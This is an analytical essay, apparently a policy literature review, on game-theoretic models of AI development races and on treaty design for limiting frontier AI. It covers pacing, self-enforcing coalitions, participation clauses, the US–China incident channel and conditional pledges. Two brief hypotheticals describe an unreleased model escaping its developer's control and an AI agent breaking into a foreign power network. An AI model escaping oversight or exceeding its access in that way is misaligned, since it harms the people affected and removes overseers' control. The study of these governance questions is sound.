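In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on how far AI has advanced beyond what people know how to make safe. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this by advancing together at speed *g*, which is called pacing.

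A firm's profits grow at a rate of *α* times its own speed minus *β* times its rival's. Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, and the disaster rate is constant whenever the leader is above the safety level. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 0.5. A firm that speeds up while its rival's speed stays the same raises its profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α*, or 1. These two numbers divide the possible outcomes into three regions.

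| Disaster rate | Stable pattern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Both firms earn more by racing, even allowing for the risk |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing, but slowing down does not pay if the rival will race regardless |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Slowing down for a while pays even against a rival that always races |

If faster safety research raises *g* to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing then becomes possible at lower levels of risk because racing brings less extra growth.

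In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, a leader at the safety level considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival also starts pacing, both are safe from then on.

Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead, because the firm behind it keeps racing until they are level. If safety has fallen too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because it would lose too much growth waiting for safety to catch up, and the danger would continue during the wait.

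A firm can sometimes benefit from pausing alone. Its rival moves ahead, but a disaster would end the rival's profits too, so the rival has its own reason not to go too far beyond the safety level. The rival's caution protects the firm that paused, even without an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh used this reasoning to calculate a minimum payoff that each firm can secure and, under some conditions, an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any date. The protection disappears if the rival doesn't believe in the danger.

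The model has only two firms, but its assumptions suggest which firms would have to take part in pacing if there were more. Suppose a third firm always races and is at least as advanced as the other two. The risk depends on the most capable AI, so the other two would give up profits by pacing without reducing the risk. A third firm that is well below the safety level does no harm until it reaches that level. Pacing therefore has to include every firm that can go beyond the safety level, but it doesn't need to include any others.

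### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Firms often have more capable AI in their laboratories than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh also considered what happens if a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that stops pacing can then race unnoticed for the length of the delay, and the lead it builds lasts even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

Pacing fails in the racing-only region however short the delay is, and it can survive any delay in the pacing-only region. Between the two regions, the longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the risk. The table uses the same numbers as before, with a discount rate of 3.

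| Disaster rate | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The units of time are arbitrary, but raising the disaster rate by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, makes the longest workable delay seven times as long. When the danger is only moderate, firms need to see each other's progress almost immediately. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could help by tracking AI that firms have not yet released.

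This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the two models differ in what firms can do with the knowledge. In the 2013 model, each team learns how strong its rivals are and then makes a single choice, so it cannot respond if a rival cuts safety. In the 2026 model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped pacing and can start racing in response. Disclosure could therefore help firms that are trying to pace but make things worse for firms already racing.

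### When two powers would join a treaty and keep it

In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting each AI chip with a secure processor that could prove how the chip was used or block forbidden uses. They also work out when two rival powers would keep a treaty based on such chips.

Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each power. If one secretly breaks it, a race follows. Let *U* be the value of winning that race, *d* the probability that it ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first power to break the treaty wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Neither power gains by breaking the treaty if

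*U*(1 − *d*)*q* < 1.

In their example, *U* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 percent, so the treaty holds as long as *q* is below 74 percent. The chips would help by exposing a breach early, which would keep *q* closer to one half. But if winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, *q* has to be below 56 percent. The limit also falls if losing to a rival is better than a catastrophe. For example, it drops from 74 to 70 percent if losing is worth 0.2 and winning is still worth 1.5.

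Aarne and Petrie state that the treaty holds for any value of *q* if *d* is greater than 1/*U*, which in the example means a risk of catastrophe above 67 percent. Their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*, or 33 percent, so the treaty holds at a lower risk than they state.

The same condition determines whether a power joins the treaty in the first place, but one power may already be ahead when it decides. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, then with the original numbers it expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it refuses the treaty. The other power expects only 0.27 from racing and would join. Aarne and Petrie argue that such a leader might still join under plausible assumptions, but in this example the risk of catastrophe would have to be above 17 percent. Alternatively, the weaker power could offer concessions that make the treaty worth more than 1.08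 to the leader.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | Developers or powers | Who suffers from a disaster | What they can see | Who must take part for restraint to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number | Everyone in the race | Nothing, their own skill or everyone's | Four of five in the first example, fewer if skill matters more |
| Han and colleagues | Two or more | The careless developer, or everyone in one version | What rivals did in the previous round | Everyone, if the race is short |
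| Fudenberg and Koh | Two | Both | The rival's progress, immediately or after a delay | Usually both |
| Aarne and Petrie | Two | Both | Breaches, after a delay | Both |

In Han and colleagues' model, developers are no more careful when a disaster would hurt everyone. Sharing the harm doesn't change the cutoffs in short races, because safe developers that lose the race already have almost nothing to lose. In long races, it makes unsafe behaviour more common. The unsafe developer's own risk stays the same while its safe rivals earn less, so others have less reason to copy the safe ones.

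The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model look ahead, and the leader knows that its own speed determines the danger it faces. The prospect of a shared disaster restrains developers that expect their own choices to affect how likely it is, but it has little effect on a developer that believes someone else will cause the disaster anyway.

Which assumption fits AI depends on the harm. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that many of the most severe risks may fall first on an AI system's own developers and users, unlike the risks of climate change. That is plausible for a product that fails and ruins its maker's reputation, but less plausible for a pandemic started with an AI system's help, which would spread to the careful developers' countries too.

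The number of players also affects how well a threat to resume racing works. With two players, carrying it out hurts only the side that broke the agreement, but with ten it also hurts the eight others that kept it. The most hopeful results come from the two-player models, so they apply better to an agreement between the United States and China than to one among ten companies.

Most of these models also assume that the winner takes everything. Han and colleagues point out that several AI systems may coexist, with different prices and specialities. Careful developers would then keep some of their customers even if a careless rival released its product first, so a smaller group of careful developers could gain from restraint.

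### What nobody has measured

None of these models estimates how likely a disaster is. With five developers, the dilemma zone runs from 33 to 94 percent, and there is no agreed estimate of the real risk to show whether the AI industry falls inside it. Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs depend on how much a firm's profits respond to its own progress and its rival's, and the values they use are only illustrative. Experiments in which people or language models play race games can show how players respond to given payoffs, but not whether real developers face those payoffs.

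The models also leave out most of the people a disaster would affect. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took losses beyond their own into account. The models omit customers too, although Han and colleagues expect customers' trust to influence how fast companies develop AI. If customers abandoned careless developers after a scandal, being careful would be less of a disadvantage, and fewer participants might be enough.

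Nobody has measured *µ*, the balance between skill and risk-taking, for real AI developers. Among the five teams in the first model, the smallest group that gains by being careful grows from two members to four as *µ* falls from 3 to 1.

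## How large a treaty can be and still hold together

No third party can enforce a treaty between states, a limit that Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treated as the essential feature of environmental agreements. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each member does better by staying and complying than by leaving, given how the others would respond.

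*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. But if a state leaves anyway, the only consequences are those that other states choose to impose. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons, even though many members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

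Economists use two conditions to test whether a treaty is self-enforcing. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. A treaty is internally stable if no member can raise its payoff by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider can raise its payoff by joining. A coalition that meets both conditions is stable, but it may still achieve very little.

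### Three members, out of ten or a hundred

Suppose each country that restrains its AI developers gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 2 and loses 5 by doing so. These are the numbers from the security example without undercutting. If *m* countries take part, each participant gets 2*m* − 5 and each outsider gets 2*m*.

This time the participants belong to a treaty and decide together whether to act. A treaty with three members acts because each gains 1. If one country leaves, the other two stop because they would each lose 1 by acting, and the country that left gets nothing. In the security example, a developer that left a group of three got 4 because the other two carried on at a loss.

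| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | 18 |

A treaty with three members is internally stable, because each member would lose 1 by leaving. It is also externally stable, because a fourth country would get 6 by staying out and 3 by joining. In any larger treaty, each member would gain 3 by leaving, because the others would carry on. The stable size is therefore the viability threshold, at which the treaty would collapse if any member left.

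As in the security example, a stable treaty has three members whether there are 10 countries or 100, but the number of countries affects how much the treaty leaves undone.

| Countries | Total gain if all take part | Total gain with a treaty of three | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| 20 | 700 | 105 | 15% |
| 100 | 19,500 | 585 | 3% |

Barrett found this pattern in 1994: when many countries share a problem, self-enforcing agreements can achieve little more than having no agreement would. The models he and others used were richer than this example because countries chose how much to pollute, rather than all or nothing. According to Grabisch and colleagues, the founding papers typically produced treaties of two or three countries. In a later paper, which used the cost and benefit functions that economists most often assume, treaties could have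 at most four members, however many countries there were.

Barrett reached the same conclusion in a model where countries meet repeatedly and can punish a cheat later. He allowed only punishments that the members would not prefer to renegotiate when the time came to carry them out, which rules out many obvious threats. For example, if one of ten members cheats, the other nine could all stop for a year, but each would lose 13 and would do better to forgive the cheat and carry on.

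### Why a large treaty may be a weak one

Real treaties have far more than three members. Finke counts 194 parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change, 190 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and 189 to the Biological Weapons Convention. Either the model omits something important or these treaties require less of most members than their size suggests.

Changing the example shows how the second could be true. Suppose each country's restraint is worth only 0.6 to every country and still costs 5. Each member would now lose 0.2 in a treaty of eight but gain 0.4 in a treaty of nine, so the stable size rises from three to nine out of ten. The nine-member treaty achieves 90 percent of the total gain from full participation, but that gain is only 10, compared with 150 before. The treaty is large because each country's restraint contributes so little that members gain only when nearly every country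 takes part.

Differences between countries can have a similar effect. Grabisch and colleagues describe a 2013 model in which large treaties were stable only if they included countries that contributed little to the common good, so membership grew much faster than the reduction in pollution. Many countries would also have done what a treaty requires without signing it. For example, a state with no frontier AI developer gives up almost nothing by promising to restrain one.

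The Paris Agreement appears to demand little of its members. They set their own emission targets, and not all of them report those targets on time. Plans were due in February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted theirs by September, according to UN Environment Programme figures that Finke cites.

### Undercutting and the stable size

The example so far includes only free-riding. If each outsider also undercuts the members, taking business worth 0.4 from each, the smallest group that gains is four of ten countries, six of twenty or nine of forty, as in the security example. These are also the stable sizes. In a treaty of four among ten, each member gets 0.6. If one left, the other three would lose 1.8 each by continuing, so they would stop and the country that left would get nothing. A fifth country would get 3 by joining and at least 8 by staying out, so it would not join. Undercutting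 therefore makes the stable treaty larger only because a smaller one would collapse.

### Countries that look further ahead

A country that leaves a treaty of ten gets 18 only if the other nine stay. But each of the nine also gains by leaving, so others may follow. The standard stability conditions leave out this possibility because they are based on the assumption that a country thinking about leaving expects no other country to join or leave.

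Grabisch and colleagues describe work on "farsighted" countries, which consider where the chain of departures would end. In the example, this changes the answer a great deal:

- A member of a treaty of five gets 5. If it leaves, another follows, and the treaty settles at three. The first to leave then gets 6, so it leaves.
- A member of a treaty of six gets 7. If it leaves, the treaty again shrinks to three, and it gets 6, so it stays.
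- A member of a treaty of seven gets 9. If it leaves, the treaty settles at six, and it gets 12, so it leaves.

A treaty of nine is stable for the same reason. If one country left, others would follow until six remained, and the first to leave would end up with 12 instead of 13. Farsighted countries can therefore sustain treaties of three, six or nine. With nine of the ten countries in the treaty, the total gain is 135 out of a possible 150.

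This depends on every government expecting the same chain of departures. If one member of a nine-member treaty thinks the other eight will remain from habit or principle, it expects 16 governments outside and leaves. Members are therefore more tempted to leave when they expect the others to stay.

### Requiring everyone to ratify

Treaties often contain a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty binds no one until a stated number or share of states has ratified it. In the free-riding example, suppose that all ten countries must ratify. If nine have done so, the tenth gets 15 by ratifying and nothing by refusing, so it ratifies. Every country is in the same position, because the treaty cannot take effect without it, so the threat that kept three members in the treaty now keeps all ten in.

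Even countries that want to free-ride would vote for such a clause, because without one they end up with a treaty of three. A country that doesn't know whether it will be among the three members, who each get 1, or the seven outsiders, who each get 6, would get 4.5 on average without the clause and 15 with it.

The clause is weak because, if one country refuses to ratify, the other nine have every reason to drop it and sign a new treaty among themselves. They would still gain 13 each, and the country that refused would get 18. A government that expects this has no reason to ratify.

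The threat doesn't have to be certain, because even a small chance that the whole treaty fails is a strong reason to ratify. Let *q* be the probability that the other nine would go ahead. Refusing is worth 18*q* on average and ratifying is worth 15, so refusing is better only if *q* is above 83 percent. With 100 countries, ratifying is worth 195 and refusing at most 198, so *q* would have to be above 98 percent. In the ten-country case, going ahead would also be harder than it sounds, because the nine would need a new clause requiring all nine to ratify, or they would lose members too.

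A clause can also require fewer than all ten countries to join. If it requires seven, each of the seven gets 9 by joining and would get nothing by refusing. But an eighth country would get 11 by joining and 14 by staying out, so it stays out. Under pure free-riding, the treaty therefore attracts no more countries than the clause requires. If negotiators set a low minimum to get the treaty started, it may never grow beyond that number.

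### What happens when people vote on the clause

*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tested minimum participation clauses in an economic experiment. Players first voted on how many of them had to join for an agreement to take effect, then decided whether to join. In theory, they should vote for the size that brings the group the greatest total gain, and an agreement of that size should then form.

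The clause was highly effective when the best outcome required every player, but when only some were needed, players often deliberately blocked agreements that would have made them money.

To illustrate the choice such players might face, suppose a treaty brings every country a benefit of 8 once six of ten take part, and each of the six gives up 5 to do so. The six gain 3 each and the other four gain 8 each. A country that blocks the treaty loses the 3 it would have gained but stops four others from getting 8 for nothing. The paper suggests that fairness may explain the blocking. That seems plausible, although players who hoped to free ride would also have had a reason to hold out.

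The result is a warning for agreements that need only a few large members. If a treaty between the United States and China would protect every other country without asking anything of them in return, the two governments might resent it enough to refuse, even if both would gain from it. The players in the experiment had much less at stake than a state would, so it can't show how much a government would give up to avoid an unfair deal. But governments also have to defend a treaty to their own voters and officials, who may care about fairness at least as much as the players did.

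### Entry-into-force rules in four treaties

The rules that decide when a treaty takes effect vary widely, even among treaties on related problems.

| Treaty | What had to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | Ratification by 11 parties with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those substances | In force on 1 January 1989, the planned date |
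| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by all 44 states on a list | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997) | Ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force in February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Ratification by 55 parties with 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions | In force in November 2016 |

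Three of the four rules require both a minimum number of countries and a minimum share of the problem. Otherwise, a treaty could take effect with only small countries that cause little of the problem, or with only a few large ones. Only the test ban treaty names the states that must ratify it.

In a student paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, Diallo (2014) coded 74 treaties by whether, to take effect, they needed ratification by particular states or groups or only a set number of ratifications. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had the first, more demanding kind of rule. Diallo argues that demanding rules protect states from free riders, while human rights treaties mainly aim to spread norms and so benefit from taking effect early. The results only partly supported this argument, and sorting treaties into two categories hides large differences between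 their rules, so the paper is suggestive at best.

A treaty's entry-into-force rule can also affect whether states join at all. Diallo cites a 2009 report by Rebecca Johnson for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which found that officials debating ratification often look at this rule to judge whether a treaty is worth joining. A low ratification threshold can make a treaty look ineffective, but a high one may stop it from ever taking effect.

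### How a high threshold creates vetoes

The test ban shows the second danger. Its list of states that must ratify covers those that had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations, so it includes nearly every country that might have built a bomb. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and the United States and China signed but did not ratify. Any one of these refusals would have kept the treaty out of force.

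A treaty that requires every state on a list to ratify is less likely to take effect the longer the list is. If each of 44 states independently has a 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 percent. If any 40 were enough, the chance would be about 93 percent. The negotiators of the test ban had a reason to reject a lower threshold, because the four missing states might be the ones most likely to test a bomb.

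A threshold based on countries' shares of emissions can also create a veto, sometimes by accident. The United States produced about 36 percent of the emissions that counted towards the Kyoto threshold, and Russia about 17 percent. As long as both were expected to join, neither could block the treaty alone. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the remaining countries had 64 percent, but only 47 percent without Russia. The treaty required 55 percent, so Russia could decide whether it took effect. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

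The Paris rule was less vulnerable because it counted the whole world's emissions. China and the United States together accounted for about 38 percent, so the agreement could have entered into force without either of them.

The free-riding example shows how much a veto can be worth. Suppose nine of the ten countries have ratified. If the treaty requires only nine, the tenth country's participation adds 2 to each member's payoff, so together they would pay it up to 18 to join, and any payment above 3 would persuade it. If the treaty requires all ten, the nine get nothing without the last country and 15 each with it, so they would pay up to 135. The last country can therefore ask for far more under the stricter rule, which gives each country a reason to be the last to ratify.

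AI treaties could face an extreme version of this problem. In the earlier chip example, a treaty had to cover more than 99 percent of the world's AI chips to prevent the harm. A clause requiring that coverage before the treaty took effect would give a veto to any country with 1 percent of those chips. The participation needed to prevent the harm may therefore be too high to require at the start. Negotiators could start with fewer states and recruit the rest later, but then the clause would no longer give the latecomers a reason to join.

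### Keeping members after the treaty starts

A minimum participation clause usually applies only once, when the treaty takes effect, so even a clause that leads every country to join does not keep them from leaving later. Suppose all ten countries ratify, the treaty takes effect, and one country leaves a year later. Its obligations end while those of the other nine continue, so it gets 18 instead of 15.

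One remedy is to impose an exit cost on members that leave. In the free-riding example, a member of any treaty with more than three members gains 3 by leaving, so an exit cost of just over 3 is enough to keep that member in, whether the treaty has ten members or 100. Grabisch and colleagues also found that an exit cost can make larger treaties stable. They suggest that it could compensate the remaining members for running the agreement with fewer contributors. With undercutting, the exit cost has to be higher while any countries remain outside. If seven of ten countries have joined and each outsider takes 0.4 from every member, a member gains at least 4.2 by leaving.

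However, an exit cost doesn't make an outsider that would get 6 outside the treaty and 3 inside any more willing to join, and may make it less willing if it fears being trapped. An exit cost gives members a reason to stay, so it works best alongside a participation clause, which gives countries a reason to join at the start.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of navies, used a different remedy. After a minimum term of about 14 years, any member could give two years' notice, and the treaty would then end for everyone. In the example, a country that left would then get a payoff of zero instead of 18. But the threat deters only a country that values the treaty. Japan gave notice because it no longer wanted the limits, and the treaty ended.

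### A treaty built around two powers

Most proposals for AI agreements start with particular states rather than a required number of members. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China, the first members of its governing Executive Council. The two countries would then try to recruit as many other states as possible. The agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

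The stability conditions explain the appeal of this design. Suppose that when a large power restrains itself, every country gains 4, but that power also loses 5. One power acting alone would have a net loss of 1, while two acting together would each have a net gain of 3. If the treaty has only these two members and either leaves, the other would be restraining itself alone and would stop, so both stay.

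But the same reasoning does not bring in smaller states. If a small state gives up 1 by restraining itself and every country, including itself, gains 0.2, it gets 8 outside the treaty and 7.2 inside. Joining leaves it 0.8 worse off however many others have joined. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to use their influence to bring in nearly all other states, through benefits such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and, if necessary, economic sanctions. That depends on the two powers having enough influence, which a treaty's voting and ratification rules cannot give them.

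Giving the two powers control also gives each a veto. Amendments need the consensus of the Executive Council, which makes the limits hard to weaken. However, challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected secret sites, also need the council's consensus. While the council has only two members, either could block an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having each power run its own verification effort, with full access to the information that the treaty's technical body collects.

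### Twelve months' notice or four

Under the same draft, a state may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula borrowed from arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. After leaving, it can still face "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These could include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

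On paper, this penalty for leaving is much greater than any gain, but the remaining members would have to impose it themselves, which is the problem Barrett started from. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres may not be credible, because carrying it out could be worse for the other members than letting the state leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

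Other proposed penalties for breaking the treaty wouldn't depend on force. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or chips could need regular approval from several states to keep working. These threats are easier to believe because they are easy to carry out. That also makes them dangerous, since a government could use such a switch against a rival that had kept its promises.

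Finke recommends a much easier exit, in which any member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. His proposal assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a limit on the computing power used for training, that a few states with some ability to develop frontier AI have not, and that members cannot shut down each other's chips. The agreement would last five years, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limit.

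The four months are based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a system at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as about four months, so members bound for longer than that could lose their lead before they were free to respond. Four months would be fairly short by the standards of past treaties, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements that Finke cites.

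The two notice periods guard against different dangers. A long period gives members more time to find out and react if one of them wants to leave and race, but it also gives an outsider that is catching up more time to overtake states that are still bound. Scher and colleagues can accept the second risk with a 12-month period because they expect the coalition to restrain outsiders by other means. Finke agrees that the choice depends on the threat from outsiders, and he would not recommend a withdrawal clause at all if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

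An easier exit may also make states more willing to join, since a government's view of AI could change quickly. But if developers expect a fixed-term agreement to end after five years, they can spend the last of those years preparing to race, as Finke points out, and the limits might need to tighten just as states lose interest in them.

### A treaty that takes effect only when there is danger

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional AI safety treaty and write that its members would need to include the United States and China. The condition in its name concerns risk rather than participation. Developers could train models above a computing threshold if they passed audits of the model and of their own security and management. If a government AI safety institute judged the risk unacceptable, the member state would have to ensure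 that development paused.

Such a condition could make a treaty easier to keep. Suppose half of all new systems are dangerous. Pausing a dangerous system is worth 4 to every country, pausing a safe one is worth nothing, and either pause costs the country that makes it 5. If a treaty paused every system, each member's pauses would bring every country an average benefit of 2 and cost that member 5, as in the free-riding example. If it paused only the dangerous ones, the benefit would be the same but the average cost would be 2.5. A member's average gain from leaving a large treaty would fall from 3 to 0.5, so even a slight loss of reputation might be enough to keep it in.

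This works only if the audits are accurate and honest. Scholefield and colleagues note that the most sensitive tests may be possible only for an institute in the developer's own country, so other members would have to accept its results. The state harmed by a pause would then also employ the people who decide whether one is necessary. A lenient institute would let its country free-ride without formally breaking the treaty. They suggest international inspections for verification, which could reduce suspicion of such leniency, but evaluating a model is harder than counting chips. They also acknowledge that current tests cannot certify that a system is safe.

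### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China are still far from any of these treaties. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, but he kept export controls on chips out of the proposal (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. They also set up a regular dialogue, which the White House named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

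*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In November, the fund manager Stephen Wu said the channel's value would depend on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him asking whether "incident" covers a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash.

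The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip technology. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments scheduled the next round of their dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

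An incident channel is much easier to sustain than a limit on development. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Telling Beijing quickly could prevent China from mistaking the accident for an attack and retaliating. If the United States gains 2 from giving the warning and loses 1 through embarrassment, it will give the warning whatever China does in similar cases. The channel then needs no participation clause or penalty for leaving.

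Reporting does more harm to the reporting country as the channel covers more kinds of incidents. For example, reporting that an unreleased model had escaped its developer's control might reveal how advanced the model was. If that harm were 5 and each report were still worth 2 to both countries, each country would lose 1 overall even if both reported everything. An agreement with a narrow definition of an incident would therefore be easier to keep, but it would leave out some of the events that the other side most needs to know about.

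The channel could still prepare the way for a stronger agreement. Scher and colleagues describe a possible six-stage path to their treaty. The second stage includes secure communication between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only in the third stage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, however, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

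## Promises that depend on what rivals do

Companies and their employees can make promises without waiting for a treaty. Many of these are conditional commitments, which bind or lapse depending on what named others do. A threshold pledge takes effect once enough people have made it. For example, an engineer might promise to stop work on a dangerous model if 500 colleagues do the same. A release clause allows a company to weaken an existing safeguard if a rival goes without one.

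### Removing the cost of going first

A threshold pledge is a form of assurance contract, which economists usually apply to money. People promise to contribute to a project, and nobody pays unless the promises add up to the full cost.

The ten developers that share reports of break-ins could use a conditional promise. A developer in this group that becomes careful loses money unless at least five others are careful too. Suppose each can sign a pledge to be careful that binds nobody until six have signed, and that all ten stay careless if fewer than six sign.

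| Other developers that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 12.6 | 12 |
| 9 | 20.4 | 18 |

Signing is never worse than refusing. Without the pledge, the first developer to become careful would have lost €3 million a year.

But a developer that expects the pledge to fail has nothing to gain by signing, so even a little paperwork could deter it. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) mentions the economist Alex Tabarrok's 1998 proposal to pay a bonus to everyone who signed a pledge that failed. If signing costs 0.1 and the bonus is 0.2, a developer gains by signing even if it expects nobody else to. All ten developers then sign, the pledge succeeds, and the sponsor pays no bonus.

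Threshold pledges are less effective against free-riding. If outsiders got all the same benefits as careful developers, a seventh developer would lose 3 by signing after six others had. So the pledge would stop growing at six signatories, just as a treaty can stop at the number its participation clause requires.

### Signing in private

An employee who goes first may be the only person the employer has to punish. Cashman's paper describes a contract that removes this risk. An administrator collects signatures to a statement and publishes all the names together once they reach a set number. If they never reach it, nobody learns who signed.

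In one of Cashman's examples, 20 percent of a workforce, whom he calls the vanguard, will speak out whatever others do. Each person named suffers a penalty of 1 − *y*, where *y* is the share of the workforce named. The penalty shrinks as *y* grows because a larger group is harder to punish. The other employees don't know how many colleagues will join. In the model, an employee on the verge of joining treats every level of participation from 20 to 100 percent as equally likely.

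If all names are public from the start, the average harm from being named is 0.40, so an employee must value speaking out at least that much to do it. Suppose instead that the administrator publishes the names only if 70 percent sign. The average harm when names are published is then 0.15. Signing also takes effort worth 0.06, even if the contract fails. Since only 37.5 percent of the possible levels lead to publication, the effort adds 0.06 / 0.375 = 0.16, which brings the minimum value to 0.31. Employees who value speaking out at between 0.31 and 0.40 will therefore sign the contract, although they would not have spoken openly.

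This advantage is easy to lose. It disappears if the effort of signing rises to about 0.094. It also depends on trust in the administrator, who could give the signers' names to the employer. With the numbers above, Cashman's formula implies that employees must be at least 96 percent sure the administrator is honest, or the contract does no better than speaking openly.

Some people may also withdraw as soon as the names appear. If signers need 60 percent of the workforce to stand by the statement, and up to a fifth of those outside the vanguard might withdraw, the administrator should wait for 70 percent to sign before publishing. In this model, the contract may never get started without a vanguard, because a single signature takes effort but cannot trigger publication.

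Cashman suggests that employees could use such a contract to report wrongdoing together. For example, AI testers who knew that their company had skipped required tests could leave signed reports with an independent lawyer, who would release them once there were enough. The model doesn't fit cases where one report would be enough, since each tester could then leave the risk to someone else.

### A pledge for AI researchers

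Publishing one's name is much easier than stopping work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, applies a threshold to both. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of each frontier lab signed. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The author left *K* and *N* open and invited others to run the scheme.

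The proposal lists seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Because the condition applies to each of them, the staff of any one lab can block the pledge. If *N* is 300 and DeepSeek's researchers are afraid to sign, 1,800 signatures at the other six would have no effect. The author expects Chinese researchers to face greater government scrutiny, and asks whether a version without them would be worthwhile.

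The website would keep signers' names secret but publish a running total for each lab, without naming the lab. The totals would help signers prepare, and might impress governments even if the pledge failed. Employers would also learn from them that an attempt was under way, a problem Cashman raises about visible counters.

A threshold protects researchers from walking out alone, but they could still lose their jobs. Those in the United States on a visa such as the H-1B would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A commenter on *what if ai safety employees unionised* doubted that many would give up shares they had not yet fully earned. Resigning would also end their bargaining power with the company.

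### Clauses that let safeguards fall

AI companies' safety frameworks set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous, but companies have included clauses that let them loosen these commitments in some circumstances. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

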